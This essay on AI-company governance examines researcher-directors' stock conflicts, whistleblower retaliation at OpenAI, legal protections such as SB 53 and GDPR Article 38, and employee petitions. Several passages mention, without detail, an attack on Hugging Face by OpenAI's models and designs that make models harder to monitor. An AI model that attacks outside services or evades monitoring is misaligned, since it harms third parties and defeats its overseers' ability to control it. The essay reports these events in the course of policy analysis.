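In one experiment, participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. When an adviser gained from a high estimate, the experimenters told some participants about this incentive but not others.

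Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden incentive to exaggerate suggested about $20, and those whose incentive was disclosed suggested about $24. Participants who knew about the incentive discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They estimated about $18 on average, compared with $17 when the incentive was hidden.

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate, as the researcher does in the standard economic model of advice. An adviser may also feel morally free to exaggerate once the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports the same team's further experiments on both mechanisms.

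Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran the coin-jar experiment again with advisers who had reputations to protect. They also found that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and suggested that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. A board would rarely benefit from such competition, because few people know an unreleased model well enough to compete with its builders as advisers.

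Other experiments found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that these results often don't carry over to real life. They say disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A researcher who overrates her own model may be sincere, which makes her bias harder to spot.

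In experiments by Sunita Sah and colleagues, disclosing a conflict of interest often reduced people's trust in advice but increased the pressure they felt to follow it. On a board, if a director declares her stock and then makes a recommendation, a colleague who rejects it may seem to be accusing her of greed.

Directors are better placed to judge a colleague's advice than strangers in a laboratory experiment, because they meet repeatedly and can compare past advice with what happened. They can't allow for a conflict of interest they don't know about, so disclosure is still worth requiring. But if nearly every employee owns stock, the board learns little from hearing that a researcher does. It would learn more from knowing how much of her stock is unvested and when she can next sell.

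### Recusal, giving up stock, pledges and fixed terms

If owning stock required recusal, hardly any employee could vote on a release. A surgeon who owns part of a rival clinic can leave the room when the clinic comes up, but almost every major decision at an AI company affects its value. Some outside directors might have to recuse themselves too, since MarketWatch's account of Anthropic's prospectus lists non-founder directors among the people whose shares became free to sell on the first day.

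A board could let the researcher present the evidence and answer questions, then ask her to leave before it debates and votes. The board would still benefit from much of her knowledge, but she could not correct another director's mistakes during the debate. Her presentation might also be biased, and the other directors could not question her about doubts that arose after she left.

Requiring directors to hold no stock removes the direct financial conflict but limits who can serve. Anthropic intends the trustees who appoint most of its directors to be "financially disinterested", and most of those it has found come from outside AI. A researcher could instead sell her stock when she joins the board, which is easier now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. She would have to wait for the sale restrictions to end, and the company would have to replace her unvested stock with fixed payments.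 If she put the proceeds in a broad share fund, she would still have a small interest in Anthropic through the fund's Amazon and Google shares. According to Dina, Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%.

The larger problem is that she would give up gains her colleagues keep. Researchers who expect the company's value to rise most would be the least willing to accept, and they may include some who understand its models best. Owning no stock also leaves other motives in place. OpenAI said in 2023 that Altman held no direct equity in the company, but he was not neutral about its growth.

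A researcher who pledges her stock to charity can keep her job and her access to the work, so the board loses no expertise. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program, Canelakes reports. The company matches each pledged share with three more for longer-serving employees and one more for newer ones. The table shows how a 5% fall in the share price affects a researcher with $10 million of stock.

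| What she pledges | Her own loss | The charities' loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $500,000 | None |
| Half, without a match | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Half, with a one-for-one match | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Half, with a three-for-one match | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |

The pledge halves what she personally loses from a delay, but with a three-for-one match, the combined loss to her and the charities rises from $500,000 to $1.25 million. If she cares about the charities as much as her own savings, the pledge gives her a stronger reason to oppose the delay, and one she can feel good about. The charities could avoid this by selling the shares at once, but many employees cannot yet give away most of their shares.

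Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder could still keep the money. Anthropic's own charitable fund also benefits from a higher valuation, because the board may add another 2% of the company to it each time the value rises by 50% above a set baseline.

A fixed term addresses the fear of losing the seat, which rules about stock don't. Unlike the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a researcher appointed for a single term that executives cannot shorten or renew doesn't have to earn reappointment. The Navy gives the director of Naval Reactors a term of at least eight years. That would be too long for a director at an AI company who had stopped training models, because they would mainly know how older models worked.

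If a researcher with governance power keeps doing research during her term, her knowledge stays current, but she still has a manager. A shorter term of two or three years, with a guaranteed research post afterwards, would let her give up research without falling far behind. As the term ended, though, she would have to think about who would assign her next project.

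## What happens to employees who object, and what protects them?

An employer may immediately dismiss a researcher who objects to a release, or give her a dull project when her term ends. Laws and company policies in the United States and Europe meant to protect employees who raise concerns mostly cover those who pass on information. They give less protection to a researcher who votes against a release or refuses to sign a safety report.

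### How often do employers retaliate?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds that the companies did not reveal themselves. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name became public, the employee said they were fired, resigned under pressure, or had their duties changed significantly.

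That figure is a poor estimate of a researcher's risk of retaliation for raising a concern, because it covers at most a few dozen people, all of whom exposed something serious enough to become a public scandal. It leaves out cases where a manager fixed the problem as soon as an employee mentioned it. Suppose 1,000 employees report problems. Managers fix 900 of the problems but punish 45 of the employees who reported them. They ignore the other 100 employees, of whom 80 let the matter drop and keep their jobs. The remaining 20 go public, and 16 of them lose their jobs. A study of the public cases would find a retaliation rate of 80%, but the rate among everyone who reported a problem would be about 6%.

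Surveys can reach people whose reports stayed inside the company. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, asks employees whether they have reported misconduct and what happened next. In 2020, 79% of the Americans who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017 and 22% in 2013. Retaliation can hardly have increased that much in seven years, so the answers probably depend a lot on how the questions are asked and on what people count as retaliation, which may include a manager's coldness as well as dismissal. Surveys of employed people also tend to miss anyone who lost a job for speaking up and has not found another.

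Neither method covers employees who saw a problem and kept quiet. They may have judged their own risk to be higher than that of colleagues who spoke up. If they were right, the measured retaliation rate understates the risk they faced. A company where nobody dares to object has no retaliation to measure, so fear is worth measuring separately, as Boeing did when it asked unit members whether they worried about reporting pressure.

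Dyck and colleagues also found that rewards can outweigh fear. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the fraud cases in health care, where fraud against the government is common, compared with 14% in other industries. The act would rarely reward a researcher who reported a dangerous model, since a model can be dangerous without anyone having defrauded the government.

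### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang had co-led a program on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. None of the three appears to have had a vote on releases or the right to stop one.

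OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three employees it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). It later told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not describe the violations or link them to METR or Hugging Face. On October 9, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

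The day before, the three had published their reply, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied leaking information to a news site that had reported on designs that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They wrote that the site's article had undermined their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

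They say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job, and the letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

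Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Koch (2026) quotes this remark in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by critics of OpenAI, some of whom help whistleblowers. According to the letter, board members and top executives knew about his work, he checked with his managers, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

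Later reports were more specific. OpenAI suspected that the three had leaked model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages would help someone conceal a leak, but many people use them for privacy. They also make it harder for the researchers to prove that the chats were harmless.

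Some evidence favours OpenAI's claim that it did not punish them for their opinions. In September, Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. According to the open letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about pacing AI development, and there is no report that the company dismissed them for it. OpenAI also had reason to worry about secrets. *Free Press Journal* notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

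Other evidence favours the researchers. Two of the three had worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company, and their contacts with outsiders were at least partly authorized. If the rules for those contacts were still changing, an employee could break one without knowing it. But both explanations could be true, since a company can sincerely want to protect its secrets and still punish people more harshly when their work has become inconvenient.

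OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared, who received it, or which rule they broke. It would be even more useful to know how OpenAI treated any colleagues outside the safety teams who shared similar material. The violation would look like a pretext if those colleagues kept their jobs, and OpenAI's explanation would be much stronger if it dismissed them too.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. They asked what the three had shared and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Citing *The New York Times*, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to ship the models on time. If this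 is right, the warning reached people who could have acted on it, unlike the warning about the O-rings, but it didn't change the plan.

The dismissals may have made other employees more cautious, as the letter claims, though nobody has measured this. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, because employees who can't tell what is forbidden may also avoid legitimate contacts. It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee has authority to review such dismissals.

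### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. It was unclear at the time what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that his memo to the board about weak security was a major reason it fired him rather than giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his departure.

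If his account is right, a message to the board made his position worse. As in the later cases, both sides agree that a researcher shared something outside the company, but they disagree about whether it was confidential and whether sharing it was the real reason.

Until 2024, OpenAI could also put pressure on employees who had already decided to leave. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million of stock he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, said it had never taken back anyone's vested stock, and released most former employees from such promises. But the promises may already have kept those who signed them quiet, and a promise of silence also makes it harder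 for outsiders to learn that it exists.

A more recent case shows how hard it is to prove why an employer dismissed someone. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower protection, present the case as part of a pattern, but the timing alone cannot show which side is right.

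### What the law protects

The table compares the main legal protections with Anthropic's own policy. Congress had not passed the federal bill by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues described its progress.

| Source of protection | Who has it | For disclosing what | To whom | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | A lawsuit, with court orders and legal fees |
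| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees of AI companies, and contractors in the 2026 version | A substantial and specific danger to the public or national security, or a breach of federal law | Federal agencies, Congress or the employer | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit; reinstatement and back pay |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, directors, former staff and applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or public authorities, and the public in limited cases | Compensation and temporary court orders; the employer must justify its action |
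| Anthropic's policy | Employees | Safety concerns and suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | The company's internal channels | None stated in the public summary |

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, would cover a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities but might not cover one who only trains them, even if she noticed the problem first. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or a superior, but a dangerous model may not violate any law.

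The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold too high. However, SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports a breach of the act itself, and the act requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A researcher can show that her employer skipped a promised test much more easily than she can show that a model might kill 50 people. This protection therefore weakens whenever a company makes its framework vaguer.

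The burden of proof favors a covered employee who sues. She has to show that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those a report accuses. Directors can therefore learn of problems that the safety staff's managers would have preferred to keep to themselves.

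SB 53 would have done little to protect the contacts that led to the OpenAI dismissals. METR and Greenblatt are neither public authorities nor superiors, so the law does not protect a message to them even if it concerns a catastrophe. The researchers would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them partly for concerns they had raised inside the company. The restriction helps protect trade secrets, which are safer with an attorney general than with a stranger. But people at evaluation organizations are often better able than an attorney general to judge whether a technical concern is sound.

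Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. Grassley's bill would not require an employee to show a breach of law or a risk of mass casualties. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned the government. Existing law might not protect that person, but the bill would if the danger was substantial and specific.

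Even a well-drafted law may help few of the people who use it. The bill would send complaints to the Labor Department first, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does for employees of listed companies who report fraud. The law professor Richard Moberly found that in the first three years of cases under that act, employees won only 3.6% of those decided by the department's investigators and 6.5% of those decided on appeal by its administrative judges. Some of the other employees had weak claims, and others settled, but a researcher could not count on getting her job back.

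The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce their models' serious risks, so the directive could protect an employee who reports that a company ignored such a risk. The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and does not have to try the company's own channel first. She can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she has good reason to think the danger to the public is imminent.

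The directive also addresses the difficulty of proving motive. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered a disadvantage, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Retaliation includes demotion, a change of duties and a poor performance review as well as dismissal, so the directive covers some subtler penalties that an ordinary unfair-dismissal case would miss. It also expressly covers board members. But employees enforce these rights through national law, and a researcher who works in San Francisco under an American contract probably could not use them to keep her job, even if she sent her report to Brussels.

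### What the companies promise

Company policies can cover concerns that the law does not. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists three ways for employees to report safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It also describes confidentiality protections meant to let staff use these channels without fear of retaliation. The October 2024 version of the policy ruled out non-disparagement terms that would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

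Anonymity gives better protection than a promise not to retaliate, because a manager cannot punish someone he cannot identify. But it works poorly for specialists. If only four people have seen a test result, an anonymous report about it exposes all four to suspicion. Anonymity also does not help a researcher who holds a named position on a committee, since her colleagues know how she voted.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected breach through the company's Raising Concerns Policy. In September 2026, OpenAI added a process for flagging misalignment in its models, which could help with problems like the early signs of the Hugging Face attack. The process covers how employees raise a concern, but they also need to know that executives will not hold it against them later.

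A company usually investigates complaints of retaliation itself, and it can change its anti-retaliation policy. An employee may be able to enforce that policy as part of her contract, depending on its wording and local law. Internal reporting channels are most useful when executives want to hear about problems but are too far from the work to see them. If an executive already knows about a danger and has decided to accept it, another internal report may only reveal who disagrees.

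### An employee the company may not punish for doing the job

European data protection law protects people for the position they hold instead of for making a disclosure. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), public authorities must appoint a data protection officer, and so must companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large amounts of sensitive data. The officer, who can be an employee, advises the organization on its legal duties, checks its compliance, and deals with the regulator.

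Under Article 38 of the GDPR, an employer may not instruct its data protection officer how to carry out her tasks, or dismiss or penalize her for performing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management. The employer must also give her the resources she needs and involve her in good time in every issue that concerns personal data. Regulators can fine a company that breaks these rules up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, even if the officer is too frightened to sue.

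Countries may protect data protection officers more strongly than the GDPR does. In Germany, an employer that is required to appoint an officer cannot dismiss her while she holds the post or for a year afterwards, unless it has grounds serious enough for dismissal without notice. Members of works councils have similar protection. In 2018, the engineering company Leistritz dismissed its officer after less than six months in the post, saying it was restructuring and would outsource the work. Restructuring was not a sufficient reason under German law, and the company argued that such strict protection was incompatible with the GDPR.

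The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in June 2022, holding that a country may require serious grounds for dismissing an officer even when the dismissal is unrelated to the officer's tasks. The German Federal Labour Court then found the dismissal invalid. If a rule covered only dismissals for doing the job, the officer would have to prove the employer's motive, and an employer that wants to punish an officer will seldom admit it. The German rule mostly avoids the need for such proof. But the Court of Justice added that national protection must not keep in the post an officer who is no longer qualified or does not perform the tasks properly.

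In a second case, the chip manufacturer X-FAB Dresden removed its data protection officer because he also chaired its works council and the company considered the roles incompatible. In February 2023, the Court of Justice held that an officer has a conflict of interest if another role lets him decide why and how the organization processes personal data. It left the German courts to apply this test, and that June the Federal Labour Court ruled that a works council's chair generally cannot serve as data protection officer, because the council decides which employee data it requests and how it uses them.

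If a legislature applied the same test to AI safety, a researcher who chose how to train a model could not hold the protected position that checked it, though someone who only tested models might be able to. The rule would keep officers from judging their own work, but it would also exclude some of the people who know the model best. Officers would still have an interest in the company's share price.

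A data protection officer has less power than her protection from dismissal suggests. She advises and monitors, but the employer can proceed against her advice. In January 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, reported that a joint inquiry had found that some officers lacked resources or expert knowledge, had conflicting duties, or did not report to top management. An employer that cannot dismiss an officer can still give her too little time and staff to find problems.

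### Votes and refusals to sign

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco sits on her employer's board and also assesses the risks of its models. On Monday, she writes to the California attorney general that a new model could help someone cause mass deaths. On Tuesday, she votes against releasing it. On Wednesday, an executive asks her to sign the model's risk report, and she refuses. The company then dismisses her from her research job.

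SB 53 covers Monday's letter if she had reasonable cause to believe what she wrote. It does not mention votes. Her vote shows the other directors that she opposes the release, but it gives them no information about a danger. Most American employees work at will, so an employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Her duties as a director require her to vote honestly, but they don't oblige the company to keep employing her as a researcher.

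The refusal to sign is harder to classify. In 1980, the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* that an employee could sue the company for firing him because he refused to take part in illegal price-fixing. State law now also forbids retaliation against anyone who refuses to take part in illegal activity. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. If the report recorded a pass on a test the model had failed, publishing it would probably be illegal, and she would have a good claim.

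If the report is accurate and concludes that the company should accept the risk, signing it breaks no law. A researcher who refuses because she thinks the danger is too great is making the kind of judgement the company wanted an expert for, but the rule protecting employees who refuse to take part in illegal acts does not cover her. Even a reasonable belief that signing would be illegal may not be enough. In 2019, a California appeals court held that an employee who relies on this rule must show that the activity would actually have broken the law. An employee who reports a suspected violation needs only a reasonable belief that the law was broken.

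A researcher could improve her position by giving a superior a written account of the danger before she votes. SB 53 would cover the memo as a disclosure if the danger was serious enough. The company might still say that it dismissed her for being uncooperative, not for the memo. The burden of proof would help her, but only after she had lost her job and found a lawyer. A researcher who voted no because there was too little evidence that the model was safe would have less to put in such a memo, since she could not point to a specific danger. Under SB 53, she would face some of the difficulty Boisjoly faced on the night before the Challenger launch.

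The 2020 American law on aircraft certification comes closer to protecting a refusal, because a supervisor who interferes with a Boeing unit member's work can face a penalty even if the member has reported nothing. Article 38 of the GDPR similarly protects data protection officers when they perform their tasks. If a safety officer's tasks included voting on releases and signing risk reports, a rule like Article 38 would protect her if she voted against a release or refused to sign, and she would not have to show that the release was illegal or that a catastrophe was likely.

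## What can researchers achieve without formal authority?

Researchers without formal authority can still complain, and can quit if nobody listens. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses to a failing organization "voice" and "exit". Managers pay more attention to a complaint from someone who could leave, but people who can leave easily may not bother to complain. Loyalty, by which Hirschman meant an attachment to the organization, keeps them there long enough to try to change it.

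Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. When a public school declines, the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it may move their children to a private school. The school then gets fewer complaints and has less reason to improve.

### Why the threat to leave carries weight

AI companies struggle to replace their best researchers. In an early 2025 commentary for Brookings, an investor recalled one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world could build a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for such people later drove the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their top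 researchers.

Suppose losing a senior researcher costs a company $20 million, and 100 researchers sign a protest. If executives expect one in ten of them to quit, ignoring the protest would cost $200 million on average. The executives would do well to drop an unpopular project worth $50 million, but they would not give up a release worth $1 billion unless at least 500 researchers signed or half of the original 100 were ready to quit. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, the potential loss was on that larger scale.

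### Greg Brockman's donations

In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. OpenAI employees criticized the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Brockman said he had made it in a personal capacity.

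Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that the super PAC Leading the Future expected the money by the end of March but had not received it by the end of June. On June 1, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post on AI policy and politics for staff, according to Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. The published post said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Ten days after it appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time".

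Employees also donated their own money to the opposing side. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, report that the top donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores and groups backing him. Bores was a congressional candidate in New York who defended the right of states to regulate AI, and Brockman wanted him to lose. In July, a group of employees pledged to pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up to counter Leading the Future.

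Brockman's message is good evidence that staff influenced him, since he named the effect on employees as a concern, but he may have had other reasons. The money was already late when he wrote, and in May he had said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it had an interest in claiming a victory. When *The New York Times* reported the reversal on September 30, the couple's representative declined to comment.

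The concession also required little sacrifice. It let Brockman keep $25 million, and Leading the Future still had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### The petition to pace AI development

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI research done by AI. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the programmer Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October counted 394 signatures from OpenAI.

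The signatories were a small share of the workforce. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate from the first evening that used LinkedIn profiles to count each company's employees. About 9.8% of employees at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI operations. Senior people signed at much higher rates than these averages.

Many of those senior people were executives, so the petition is weak evidence that staff can influence their superiors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Sam Altman did not sign, as The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* notes, but the next day he said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. Axios'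 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause on June 4, almost two months before the petition. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only a week earlier, which gave its executives another reason to support the idea.

The staff added proof of how many of them were worried. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A researcher who privately fears that AI is moving too fast may not know whether her colleagues agree. Once hundreds of them have said so under their own names, she risks less by raising the subject at work.

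The petition got this support partly by asking for little. It did not ask any company to slow down, and Mowshowitz thinks its vagueness was deliberate, so that people who disagreed about the danger could all sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, complained that it was "softpedaling" the chance that AI destroys civilization. A blunter text would have drawn fewer signatures, and probably no endorsement from the employers.

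Anthropic and OpenAI later made their own pledges to slow AI development. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that this unsettled some of their customers. The petition may have made it easier for the companies to make those pledges, but executives had been talking about slowing down before it appeared, so they might have made them anyway.

### OpenAI's change of position on state laws

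OpenAI used to resist state regulation of AI. By October 2026 it had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped change the company's position. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that what "ultimately drives our policy positions" is what the company sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing.

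People close to the companies gave Curi a less flattering explanation. They said executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable, so they tried to shape the rules instead of blocking them. A late endorsement fits this account well, because a company gives up little by endorsing a bill that is likely to pass anyway.

All three explanations predict the same endorsements, so we can't use the endorsements to determine which is right. Staff may have influenced the timing more than the direction. An executive who already expects to accept a law has less reason to hold out if doing so also annoys researchers he wants to keep. A bill that researchers supported but that was unlikely to pass would be a better test of their influence, since OpenAI would gain less from backing it.

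### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly criticized its safety practices. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed the concerns. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

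Coxon's resignation and the agreement of current employees strengthened each other. Coxon gave up a valuable job by resigning, which made the warning hard to dismiss as a bid for attention or promotion. A company can still describe someone who leaves as disgruntled or out of date, but that is harder to say of employees who see its models every day and could lose their jobs for agreeing.

Coxon's resignation drew a surge of public attention to the risks of AI, but its effect on Anthropic's decisions is much less clear. Anthropic's leaders had signed a petition about these dangers roughly six weeks earlier, so a warning about extinction did not contradict their public statements. Coxon objected to what the company did, and there is no public sign that Anthropic delayed or changed a model in response.

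### Military contracts and unions

The best-known success of this kind came in 2018, when more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen reportedly resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. But the principles were company policy, which Google could rewrite, and in February 2025 it dropped the pledge on weapons.

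Employees had less success in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that staff at both companies urged their employers to resist the same pressure. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* says that OpenAI signed its own military deal the same day. The letter may have come too late to affect the negotiations. Curi reports that researchers did complicate Anthropic's later attempts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon.

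A union could make such campaigns more durable, because it outlasts any one petition and can support members whom the company punishes. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because they objected to the company selling AI to defence customers.

Union membership alone would not give them a say over those sales. A British employer can choose to recognize a union, and if it refuses, a state body can order it to negotiate once the union shows enough support among the staff, but only over pay, hours and holidays. The staff could not count on strikes either, since British law protects them only in disputes over matters such as working conditions and employees' duties. A strike against a military contract might lose that protection unless the staff could connect it to the work they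 had to do. The union's strongest rights, like those of a German works council, would cover questions that have little to do with the dangers of a model.

### Where the influence runs out

Curi describes the influential researchers as a "small cadre". A company that would pay almost anything to keep one of them may not mind losing the junior tester who first sees a worrying result, so the tester needs a famous colleague to take up the problem. Even well-regarded employees have no guarantee that their dissent will be tolerated. Curi took OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers as a sign that the company would accept only limited dissent.

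Researchers' leverage also depends on the labour market. If investors became less generous, or if more people learned to train large models, a threat to leave would worry executives less. AI could have the same effect. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about AI that automates AI research. If that happens, companies would need fewer researchers, and staff would lose bargaining power at the time they considered the decisions most dangerous.

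So far, informal pressure has had more visible effects on what companies say than on which models they release. Brockman's donation, the petition and the state bills all concerned politics. The clearest evidence that safety concerns have delayed releases at OpenAI is Zico Kolter's testimony about the Safety and Security Committee, which has formal power. By contrast, the two employees who reportedly warned executives before the Hugging Face attack did not change the company's plans.

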